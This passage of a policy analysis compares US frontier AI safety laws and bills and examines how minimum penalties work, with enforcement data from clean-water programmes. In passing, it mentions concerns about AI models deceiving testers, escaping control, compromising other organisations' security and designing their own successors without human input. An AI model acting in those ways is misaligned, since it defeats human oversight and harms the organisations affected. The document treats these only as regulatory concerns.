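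Anthropic supported SB 53 and gave how prescriptive the bill was as one reason, contrasting its disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. That description fits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, which told companies what to build, but it fits less well with the bill's testing rules, which let developers choose their own tests. Anthropic also said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. Companies have less reason to oppose a bill that requires little new work, however detailed it is.

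### New York gains detail and loses penalties

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finalized SB 53. New York governors can negotiate changes with the legislature when they sign a bill, and the legislature then passes those changes as a separate amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December under such an agreement.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
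|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money test for coverage or heavier duties | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
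| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of the computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Before Hochul acted, the Future of Privacy Forum compared California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and found SB 53 more detailed and the RAISE Act stricter in its enforcement. The amendments then added most of California's detail to the RAISE Act, including the ten topics for the safety framework and the transparency report. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the ban on release. New York's law became more specific but less strict, which suggests that detail was not the main obstacle.

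Another reason for the changes was consistency with California. Hochul presented the final Act as a common benchmark with that state, and companies prefer to follow one set of definitions in both. This explains why New York copied the framework, but it explains the penalties less well, since a company can follow identical duties in two states even if their fines differ.

California's law partly limited how strict later state laws were. New York, and later Illinois, used its $1 million maximum penalty as the figure for a first violation. But New York kept its own 72-hour deadline and added an office with power to write rules.

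### Illinois, Colorado and the EU

Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously in 2026, with OpenAI's support. Legislators weren't reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, which became public only after the governor signed the bill. SB 315 requires the yearly audit that California's sponsors had given up. The audit is detailed and costly, but it applies only to a handful of very large companies and mainly checks whether they follow their own frameworks.

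Colorado had a much harder time with a broader law. Its 2024 AI Act concerned discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The central duty was to use "reasonable care" to protect people from it, and the attorney general could write rules specifying what that duty required. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but expressed reservations publicly. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then repealed it before it took effect.

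The Act contained detailed duties, such as impact assessments, but its central duty of reasonable care was vague. It applied to companies that used AI as well as those that built it, so banks, employers and landlords all had reason to worry about the cost. The vague duty didn't prevent their opposition and may have added to it, because a small employer can't easily tell what reasonable care requires when it uses software bought from someone else. Frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem because they cover so few companies.

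The EU postponed rules for similar uses of AI. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The EU moved the date to December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Industry had complained about the cost. The standards bodies writing the technical specifications for the Act's general requirements had also fallen behind, and companies said they couldn't prepare for duties that nobody had yet explained. Lawmakers therefore delayed the duties partly because the detail they had delegated was missing. They kept the original schedule for the duties on general-purpose models, which already had a finished code of practice.

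In these cases, the number of companies a law covers and the burden it puts on them predict what happens to it better than how specific it is. This is only a rough pattern, because the laws also differ in many other ways, as did the politics around them.

### When legislatures write detailed statutes

Political scientists have studied legislative detail for decades, but mostly to find out when legislators trust the executive branch to fill in a law. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) examined 257 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992. For each one they counted the share of main provisions that gave an agency authority, then counted how many of 14 kinds of constraint Congress had attached, such as deadlines, reporting duties and public hearings. They combined the two into a measure of discretion:

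discretion = r × (1 − c)

Here r is the share of provisions that delegate, and c is the share of the 14 constraints that appear in the law. If half the provisions delegate and Congress uses seven of the constraints, the agency's discretion is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If Congress uses none, it is 0.5.

They found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the president belonged to the other party. It also delegated more in technical fields, and less in areas such as taxation, where members care a great deal about who gets what. They argue this is because legislators compare the drawbacks of writing a policy themselves with those of letting someone else write one they may dislike.

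John Huber and Charles Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) used the length of statutes to measure detail, since a longer law on the same subject usually leaves officials less choice. They studied Medicaid managed care laws that American states passed in 1995 and 1996, and labour laws in 19 parliamentary democracies. The states wrote longer laws when the legislature and the governor were in conflict, provided that legislators had enough time and staff to draft them. In the parliamentary countries, coalition and minority governments tended to write longer laws than single-party majority governments, because the parties had less reason to trust whichever minister would carry out the law.

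These findings partly fit frontier AI. The subject is technical, and Democrats held both the legislature and the governorship in California, New York and Illinois, so legislators had less reason to limit the executive's discretion. But California left most safety choices to developers rather than agencies, and neither study set out to measure that kind of delegation. SB 53 could therefore score low on agency discretion even though the legislature decided hardly any of its safety content. Counting words would also be misleading, because a statute can describe ten topics at length without specifying what a company must do about any of them.

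The two studies also examined laws that had passed, so they show what legislators wrote once they had agreed to act. They can't show how many bills failed because of their detail. That would require comparing failed and successful bills on the same subject, and there have been too few frontier AI bills for a statistical test.

The research may be more useful for predicting what Congress will do. Legislators who distrust the president's appointees have a strong reason to put safety duties in the statute, even if they would rather leave technical choices to experts. A law written by the president's allies would probably leave more for federal agencies to decide.

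### Whether California will strengthen its law

OpenAI's position on California's law has changed considerably. In August 2025, while the legislature was still working on SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Without naming the bill, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which builders often blame for delays. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 that year, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

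On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. Its post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, called for developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity duties throughout a model's development. These duties would have gone beyond reporting and applied to OpenAI itself.

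Critics suspected several motives. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established companies, though he added that the safeguards might also be necessary. Lehane had made a related point in his 2025 letter, which asked the state to exempt smaller developers from duties that large companies could bear more easily. How much the change would protect established companies depends on which developers it covered. If California applied it only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as it does with the framework duty, most start-ups would be exempt, but a rival just above that threshold would find the cost much harder to bear than OpenAI would.

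The Next Web reported that Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider journalist, thought the request let OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, though he found OpenAI's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier behaviour. He thought hearing from OpenAI that a model can be dangerous before release would help policymakers.

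The timing partly supports the sceptics. The legislature's session ended on August 31, ten days after the request, which left little time to draft and pass an amendment. OpenAI had also backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On September 9 it endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two AI auditing bills, after both had passed the legislature, and Newsom signed them the same day. However, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill that legislators were still considering. He said the company had reconsidered some bills because AI's capabilities had recently jumped.

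The legislature didn't close the gap in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident before it adjourned. The two auditing laws regulate auditors more than developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to be audited, although an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability. Even so, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills. It said they would create a separate California system while national and international standards were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

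On September 18, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the auditing laws and asked a group of experts to recommend further changes by November 16. The order revived parts of SB 1047 that he had rejected, including the emergency shutdown, or "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Another proposal, listed in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, would widen the incident definition to include events like the Hugging Face attack.

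He released the recommendations on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises the main ones:

- the state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards;
- independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment;
- companies would have to report more kinds of incident;
- the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
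- the state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

Together, these recommendations would go further than SB 1047 in some respects and move California away from letting developers define adequate safety for themselves. But the legislature would have to enact most of them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

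California's experience offers some evidence that a weak first law leads to a stronger one. Fourteen months after signing SB 53, the governor who had vetoed the shutdown requirement was recommending one. But he changed his position after a series of alarming incidents that SB 53 had done little to bring to light. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in voluntarily. SB 1047 might have required a report. Its June 2024 version covered incidents in which a model acted on its own or its controls critically failed, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. A weak law is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it makes companies report the failures that would persuade legislators to act.

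### Federal proposals and state laws

Congress could strengthen the state laws or stop them from developing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that called for national AI standards and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). California's government replied that the order threatened laws on frontier models, child safety and deepfakes (images or recordings faked with AI). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an Act of Congress to override one.

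In March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress pass such an Act, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives met Trump in Washington at the end of September and endorsed relying on the industry to regulate itself. Some members of Congress want binding rules instead, and Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have a bill in addition to the one from Hawley and Blumenthal. By mid-November Congress had not enacted a frontier safety law.

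The effect of a federal law would depend largely on whether it allowed stricter state rules. If it set a floor, California could still add audits or shutdown powers. If it set a ceiling, states could enforce nothing stronger than the federal text, so a weak compromise in Congress would override the stronger protections in state laws along with the differences between them.

OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible safeguards that Congress can later turn into a national law, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". He says this "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But if Congress copied today's state laws and barred the states from going further, the $1 million penalty and the narrow incident definition would apply nationwide, and only Congress could change them.

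## How minimum penalties work and the arguments about them

Today's frontier AI laws let enforcers ask for less than the maximum penalty, and a minimum penalty would take away some of that freedom. Its effect would depend partly on the amount and partly on how enforcers, judges and companies act once they know that a proven violation will bring at least that amount.

### Ways to set the amount

A legislature can set a minimum penalty as a fixed sum for each violation, a sum for each day the violation lasts, or a share of the company's turnover. It can also require the company to give up at least what it gained from the violation.

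The table applies these designs, at invented rates, to the same violation by two companies. One has yearly revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the state laws, and the other has $68 billion, roughly the current annualized revenue of a leading laboratory. The violation lasts 30 days and adds 5% to each company's revenue during that time, at no extra cost.

| Minimum penalty | Company with $500 million | Company with $68 billion |
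|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million per day | $30 million | $30 million |
| 1% of yearly turnover | $5 million | $680 million |
| The gain from the violation | About $2 million | About $280 million |

A fixed sum is the simplest to apply, but the larger company would barely notice it. A daily sum gives both companies a reason to stop quickly. A share of turnover rises with the company's size but not with the seriousness of the offence, so filing a form late could cost as much as hiding a test result unless the legislature sets different shares for different violations.

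Recovering the gain fits the offence more closely, but someone has to estimate what the company would have earned if it had obeyed the law. It also deters too little by itself. A company that expects enforcers to catch it one time in four, and then only has to give the money back, still profits on average. The penalty would have to be more than four times the gain for the company to expect a loss.

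Friedman (1981) compares penalties based on the offender's benefit with penalties based on the damage to the victim. He concludes that for many crimes the dollar amount of the efficient fine should vary with the offender's income, but he found it harder than he had expected to determine whether the rich should pay more or less. Damage is an awkward basis for frontier AI penalties because a company can take a serious risk without harming anyone, or cause a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's assets.

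The EU sometimes requires member states to set the maximum fine for an offence at or above a stated level, which is different from setting a minimum fine for each offender. *Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024), on environmental crime, gave member states until May 2026 to adopt such maximums for companies. For offences such as illegal discharges that endanger people, the maximum fine must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. For others, such as trading in protected species, it must be at least 3% or €24 million.

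*European Union requirements regarding criminal law and civil and administrative sanctions* (Kert, 2025) uses the term "minimum maximum penalties" for rules that stop a national legislature from setting a trivial cap but still let a judge impose a small fine. The directive also requires countries to let courts treat certain circumstances as grounds for a heavier penalty, such as a company's substantial profit from the offence, or a lighter one, such as the company giving the authorities evidence they couldn't otherwise have found. According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, earlier rules on penalties had not been sufficient.

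Congress could borrow the idea. If it overrode state frontier AI laws, it could exempt those whose maximum penalties reached a certain level, which would give states a reason not to compete for companies by setting low caps.

Press reports don't always make clear whether a bill's penalty is a fixed sum or a maximum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a federal proposal with "a civil penalty of $1 million per violation", which could be either.

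### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to participate in the programme and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials needed to run it. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting both duties. Anyone who broke these rules would be fined "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", with no upper limit.

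The bill is exact about the fine and vague about the duty. It lists five kinds of material that the Secretary may ask for:

- the system's code;
- its training data;
- its weights;
- its interface engine or other implementation;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

But the requests "may include" these, so the Secretary could ask for more or for less. The bill sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't define participation.

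Suppose the Secretary asks for a copy of a model's weights. The developer fears theft and offers to let officials inspect the weights on its premises instead. It could argue in court that a copy isn't "necessary", and since *Loper Bright* the judge wouldn't have to accept the Secretary's reading. But if the developer lost after 60 days, it would owe at least $60 million. Many developers would probably hand over the copy rather than risk that, so the minimum gives the Secretary considerable power to decide what the duty means.

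The bill doesn't require a system to pass the tests. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the system the next day without owing a penalty. The minimum penalty therefore protects the government's access to information, and Congress would have to pass another law to require a level of safety.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is enthusiastic about the act, though it gives its author's personal view. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI far more capable than people. The assessment praises three features of the act. The government would learn about the most advanced systems before their release. Its testers would concentrate on dangers such as loss of control and deception by AI. The department would have to send Congress a plan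 for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include nationalisation as an option.

The assessment also finds two gaps. The plan wouldn't have to explain how the United States could prevent or manage the development of superintelligence abroad, and developers wouldn't have to disclose anything before they trained a system or used it internally. The second criticism may be slightly too strong, because the bill covers people who take steps to start a training run, and the duty to answer requests has no exception for unreleased systems. However, the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a half-trained model doesn't count yet, and whether the daily fine applies could depend on whether that argument is right.

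MIRI doesn't assess the fine itself. It only welcomes a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones" on AI development.

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from July, handles penalties in almost the opposite way. It would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes it as bipartisan.

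| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum penalty | $1 million a day | None |
| Maximum penalty | None | $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an emergency order |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million from the technology |
| Small mistakes | No exception | No violation if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery |
| Voluntary disclosure | Not mentioned | The Secretary must consider it when setting the penalty |
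| Who imposes the penalty | Not stated | The Secretary, after notice and a hearing |

Hawley has since turned to liability for harm. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that on September 30 he called for companies to pay for damage caused by AI agents they designed recklessly. He also wants prosecutors to be able to charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes but don't create reasonable safeguards. These penalties would be tied more closely to actual harm than a daily fine is, but courts would have to decide which designs were reckless and which safeguards were reasonable.

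### How large a penalty has to be

In a 1968 article, the economist Gary Becker treated a possible offender as someone who weighs costs against benefits. On that view, a company that cares only about money will obey the law if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that it ends up paying a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what it gains by breaking the law. The chance p depends on someone noticing the violation, bringing a case and winning it.

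Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by releasing a model before giving the government its training data. If the developer has a 10% chance of paying a penalty, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it. A penalty of $1 million a day would take more than 200 days to reach that level. If the chance rises to 50%, the penalty must exceed $40 million, which would take just over 40 days. A single penalty at SB 53's $1 million maximum wouldn't deter this developer even if it were certain to pay.

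A daily penalty doesn't always make a longer violation less attractive, because the developer's gain can grow each day too. If early release brings in an extra $500,000 a day and the developer has a 10% chance of paying a penalty of $1 million a day, the expected penalty is $100,000 a day, so the developer can expect to profit from each extra day.

Companies also worry about their reputations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds reputational damage to the penalty in a hypothetical example in Indian rupees. Compliance costs 100 million a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and reputational damage is another 1 billion. With a 15% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes, breaking the law has an expected cost of 525 million, about five times the cost of complying. Complying is cheaper as long as that chance is above about 3%. A heavy penalty can therefore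 have little effect if the regulator has too few staff to detect and punish breaches.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) also put detection first. They ask whether anyone can observe compliance and whether an agency has the legal power, expertise and budget to enforce the law. A company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, but a large fine deters it only if there is a meaningful chance of detection. They conclude that money for monitoring may do more than higher penalties. Higher fines can still help. In *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found that drivers in Israel ran far fewer red lights when the fine rose.

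A legislature may prefer to raise the fine because inspectors cost money. Economic theory offered some support for this by showing that, under certain conditions, the best fine takes everything the offender owns, which lets the state spend as little as possible on catching people. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that this result generally fails when offenders differ in wealth. The best fine is then usually below the wealth of the richest, and may be below the wealth of most.

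Mistaken accusations are another reason for restraint. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who try to game automated decisions. If the harm from wrongly punishing someone grows faster than the punishment, the best punishment can stay the same when cheating becomes more profitable, and the enforcer should catch more cheats. For example, if the best penalty were $50 million and the gain from cheating rose from $5 million to $10 million, the enforcer should keep the penalty and raise the chance of punishment from 10% to 20%.

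The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would deter some violations better than others because some are easier to detect. Model releases are public, so officials would soon notice a company that had released a model without joining the testing programme, but they might never find out that a company in the programme had left one dataset out of its reply.

### What $1 million a day would mean to a company

A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take almost three-quarters of that, and few companies could survive it for long.

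Anthropic is much larger. Its share-sale prospectus listed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) put revenue for the third quarter alone at roughly $17 billion. Four quarters at that rate would total $68 billion, the figure in the table of penalty designs.

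| | Company with $500 million a year | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per day | $1.4 million | $185 million |
| $1 million a day as a share of revenue | 73% | 0.5% |
| Time needed to take in $1 million | About 18 hours | About 8 minutes |

The Anthropic figures are rough because the company's revenue is growing fast and the quarterly total is rounded. The fine also looks larger when compared with profit instead of revenue. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted accounting, and an operating loss of $693 million without those adjustments. A fine of $1 million a day over those six months would have totaled $181 million, about 11% of the adjusted profit.

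Even so, a laboratory of that size could treat the minimum as a fee for staying out of the testing programme. A much larger penalty, which the bill allows courts to impose but doesn't require, would deter it more.

### When a minimum changes nothing

A minimum raises the penalty only if the enforcer wins a case and would otherwise have accepted less. In an invented example, companies violate the same law ten times. Nobody discovers six of the violations. Officials know about two others but decide not to act. A court fines one company $3 million and another $200,000.

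| | Total fines | Average per violation |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | $3.2 million | $320,000 |
| $1 million minimum, same cases brought | $4 million | $400,000 |
| $1 million minimum, smaller case dropped | $3 million | $300,000 |

A $1 million minimum is five times the smaller fine but raises the average penalty by only a quarter, because it doesn't change the $3 million fine or reach the eight violations that never went to court. If officials decide that $1 million is too much for the smaller offence and drop the case, the average falls below its original level.

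Settlements can also weaken a minimum penalty. If the minimum applies only after a court finds a violation, a company can agree to pay less without admitting one. A legislature could extend the minimum to settlements, but companies would then have less reason to settle, and the state would have to take more cases to trial.

### Why a legislature might still want one

Legislators may not trust officials to seek large enough penalties. An attorney general with a small staff may accept a token payment from a company that can afford years of litigation. A governor may want to keep a large employer in the state. A minimum penalty helps officials resist such pressure, because they can tell the company that the law doesn't let them ask for less.

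The company can still press him not to bring the case, though. This matters a lot for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which doesn't name an enforcer. An administration that disliked the law could ignore violations. Legislators could make that harder by requiring officials to publish their reasons for closing a case, or by letting someone else bring it.

Minimums also make the cost of a violation easier to predict. Suppose a safety manager wants $3 million for a secure system to send training data to the government. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, she could tell her board that a proven violation lasting one week would cost at least $7 million. Under SB 53, she could say only that the penalty for one violation would be between nothing and $1 million. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not help her predict the worst case, since it has no maximum.

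A minimum can also express the legislature's judgment of how serious an offence is, which fits Schoenbrod's view of what elected members are for. Members don't need to know how to test a model to decide the least that a company should pay for hiding information from the government.

### How prosecutors and courts may respond

Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and a minimum can make them reluctant to bring minor ones. Suppose a company sends the Secretary the wrong version of a file and corrects it three days later. The minimum penalty would be $3 million. A prosecutor who thinks $50,000 would be fair can't ask for that, so he may decide that the mistake wasn't a violation. He would then be using in private the discretion that a judge would have used in open court to set the amount.

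In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) argues that when courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, they convict less often as the penalty rises. On his account, the probability of conviction (p) and the penalty (F) in Becker's formula are connected, although the formula is often read as if a government could set them independently. Very high penalties for every offence could then encourage crime, and Andreoni concludes that the penalty should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

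A simple version of the model shows how this can happen. The court can make two mistakes: it can penalise an innocent company or let a guilty one go. Suppose it considers these mistakes equally bad when the penalty is $10 million. Suppose also that the harm of a mistaken penalty rises with the square of its size, so that a mistaken $20 million penalty is four times as bad as a mistaken $10 million one. The court will then penalise the company only if the probability of guilt is at least

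F² / (F² + 10²)

with F in millions of dollars. If the strength of the evidence varies evenly from case to case, between 0% and 100%, the results are as follows.

| Penalty | Probability of guilt the court requires | Cases the state wins | Average penalty per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 50% | $5 million |
| $20 million | 80% | 20% | $4 million |
| $30 million | 90% | 10% | $3 million |

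The penalty in the last row matches the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum for a 30-day violation. It is three times as high as in the first row, but the state wins only a fifth as many cases, so the average penalty falls by 40%.

This depends on how strongly the court reacts. If the harm of a mistaken penalty grew only in proportion to its size, the average would rise from $5 million to $7.5 million. Courts also aren't supposed to change the standard of proof with the size of the penalty, and in American civil cases the state usually has to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't specify whether its fine is civil or criminal. But even a judge who applies the civil standard can avoid a harsh result by reading an unclear duty narrowly, or by finding that the company lacked fair notice.

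The effect should be weak when the evidence is overwhelming. If a report was due on Monday and arrived on Friday, a court that wants to be 90% certain of a violation can be. If the charge is that a company failed to "participate" properly, the court has much more room for doubt. Minimum penalties therefore suit exact duties better than vague ones.

Legislatures sometimes make the same trade themselves. Teichman (2018) describes offences that require less proof and carry lower penalties because the risk of punishing the wrong person is greater. A frontier AI law could follow that pattern by setting a modest minimum penalty for a failure that is easy to prove, such as a missing report, and a high maximum but no minimum for concealing a danger.

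### Small companies, small mistakes and silence

A flat minimum is hardest on the companies with the least money. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use, whatever their revenue, so a start-up that adapted a freely available model could be covered. If the start-up had $10 million and broke the rules for 20 days, it would owe at least $20 million. It couldn't pay the second $10 million, so that part of the fine would deter it very little.

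Legislators could exempt small companies, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, or set the minimum as a share of turnover. An exemption is a problem if a small company can release a dangerous system. A minimum based on turnover would still apply to small companies, but a start-up with almost no revenue would owe almost nothing.

Minimums can also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. Suppose a developer discovers that it left a dataset out of its answer to the Secretary 40 days ago. If it reports the mistake, it owes at least $40 million. If it quietly corrects its records and has a 10% chance of paying that sum later, its expected penalty is $4 million. Halving the penalty for companies that report wouldn't be enough, because the developer would still owe at least $20 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the penalty were below $4 million.

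*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, legal protections that could avoid this problem. A company that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty or none, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A minimum penalty with no exception for such companies would weaken this protection. A legislature could write that exception into the clause that sets the minimum, and keep the full minimum for companies that knew about a violation and hid it.

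### Counting violations

The number of violations can affect the total penalty more than the amount set for each one. Suppose a developer has deployed two advanced systems and refuses for 30 days to give the Secretary the weights of either. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill forbids both withholding the weights and deploying a system while withholding them, but it doesn't explain how to count overlapping violations.

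| Method of counting | Minimum after 30 days |
|---|---|
| One continuing violation | $30 million |
| One for each system | $60 million |
| Two for each system, one for withholding and one for deployment | $120 million |

Doubling the daily minimum to $2 million would only double the first total, to $60 million, while using the last counting method instead of the first would quadruple it. Officials can count one violation if they think the minimum is too harsh, or four if they want to pressure the company, so fixing the daily sum leaves them much of the discretion that the minimum was supposed to remove.

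A small minimum penalty can also add up to an enormous one when it applies to each violation. If a law set a minimum of $5,000 for a false safety statement and counted one violation for every user who saw it, a statement seen by two million people would carry a minimum penalty of $10 billion.

The minimum also depends on when the daily count starts, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't specify. The count could start from the Secretary's request, after a reasonable time to reply, or from a court's decision that the request was lawful. If a developer sued and lost after two years, the minimum could be $730 million counting from the request, but almost nothing counting from the decision. Counting from the request would deter companies from making reasonable challenges, while counting from the decision would reward them for delay. Congress could give developers a fixed time to reply and pause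 the count only while a court heard a serious objection, provided the developer handed over everything that wasn't in dispute.

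## What minimum penalties have done in other fields

Several older laws impose minimum penalties or similar fixed charges, so there is some evidence of their effects. Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, count two US states, New Jersey and California, that impose mandatory penalties under their clean-water programmes. Anyone who discharges waste water through a pipe into a river or the sea needs a permit, which limits the amount of each pollutant. Permit holders test their own waste water and send the results to the state, so a regulator can often find a violation by comparing the reported amount with the permit limit, without visiting the plant.

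### New Jersey since 1991

New Jersey passed its Clean Water Enforcement Act in 1990, after years in which regulators had often let violations go unpunished. FindLaw, a legal website, reproduces the central instruction, which is that the state's environment department "shall assess, with no discretion" a minimum penalty for certain violations:

- $1,000 for each serious violation, which means exceeding a limit by at least 20% for a hazardous pollutant or 40% for any other;
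- $5,000 for a violation that makes the company a "significant noncomplier", for instance by exceeding the same limit in four months out of six;
- $100 for each pollutant that the company leaves out of a monitoring report.

The department has six months to impose the penalty for a serious violation, and it can always ask for more than the minimum. But it can also end up with less than the minimum. *Mandatory Minimum Penalties* (Coyne and Metzger, 2004), a report for a Texas advocacy group that favours such laws, notes that the Act let the department settle a disputed penalty for half the original sum. A company that contested a $1,000 penalty might therefore pay only $500.

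Serious violations fell from 847 in 1992 to 192 in 2010, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *2010 Annual Report of the Clean Water Enforcement Act* (2011). The number of violations that resulted in a penalty fell from 2,483 to 576.

Most of the improvement came early. Coyne and Metzger report that serious violations fell by 87% between 1992 and 2000, which would leave about 110. If their count is comparable with the department's, serious violations then rose by roughly three-quarters over the next decade, with the penalties still in force. Inflation may be part of the reason, because the Act did not adjust the minimums for it.

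It is hard to say how much of the early fall the minimums caused. Complete records start in 1992, after the penalties had taken effect, so violations before and after can't be reliably compared. Inspections fell by 43% between 1992 and 2000, and a new governor cut the department's budget by 10% in 1994. Companies report most of their own violations, so fewer inspections wouldn't automatically reduce the count, but some companies may have reported less honestly when inspected less often. The Act also gave local sewage authorities more power over the factories that discharge into their systems. Neither report compares New Jersey with a state that lacked minimum penalties.

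### California's $3,000 penalty

California's law took effect in January 2000. Until then, enforcement depended on the workload and priorities of the state's water boards, which made penalties uneven, according to the California Water Boards' *Water Code Violators Held Accountable Under Mandatory Minimum Penalty Law*. Only 1% of violations in 1996–97 led to a fine.

The law set a minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious violation, which it defined much as New Jersey did. The same minimum applied to smaller violations once a facility had committed four in six months. In 2004 the state extended the minimum to late monitoring reports, at $3,000 for every 30 days of delay.

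For years, the boards often didn't impose the penalty. According to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Report of the Statewide Initiative On Mandatory Minimum Penalty Enforcement* (2009), the boards' database listed 18,442 violations that called for the minimum by the end of 2007, and 7,880 of them (43%) had not received it. When staff checked the records, they found that the backlog was actually larger, with 12,348 violations at 464 facilities that had led to no enforcement action. Unlike New Jersey, California had set no deadline for imposing the penalty.

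In 2008 the boards began to clear the backlog, mostly by sending letters that invited facilities to admit the violations and pay. By March 2009 they had started action on 99% of the violations. But 171 facilities disputed their penalties, and the campaign took staff away from other work. The Los Angeles office put its whole enforcement unit on the backlog for months, which delayed inspections and responses to complaints. It had also planned to seek more than the minimum in at least four cases, but decided to seek only the minimum because it had fallen so far behind.

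Officials had expected up to 10% of facilities across the state to deserve more than the minimum, but staff put fewer than 1% in that group. The boards had rarely asked for more in the past either, so the law may not have caused this, but the $3,000 minimum had in practice become the standard penalty. A legislature that sets a low minimum for serious offences risks the same result if the enforcer is short of staff.

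### Exemptions and later changes

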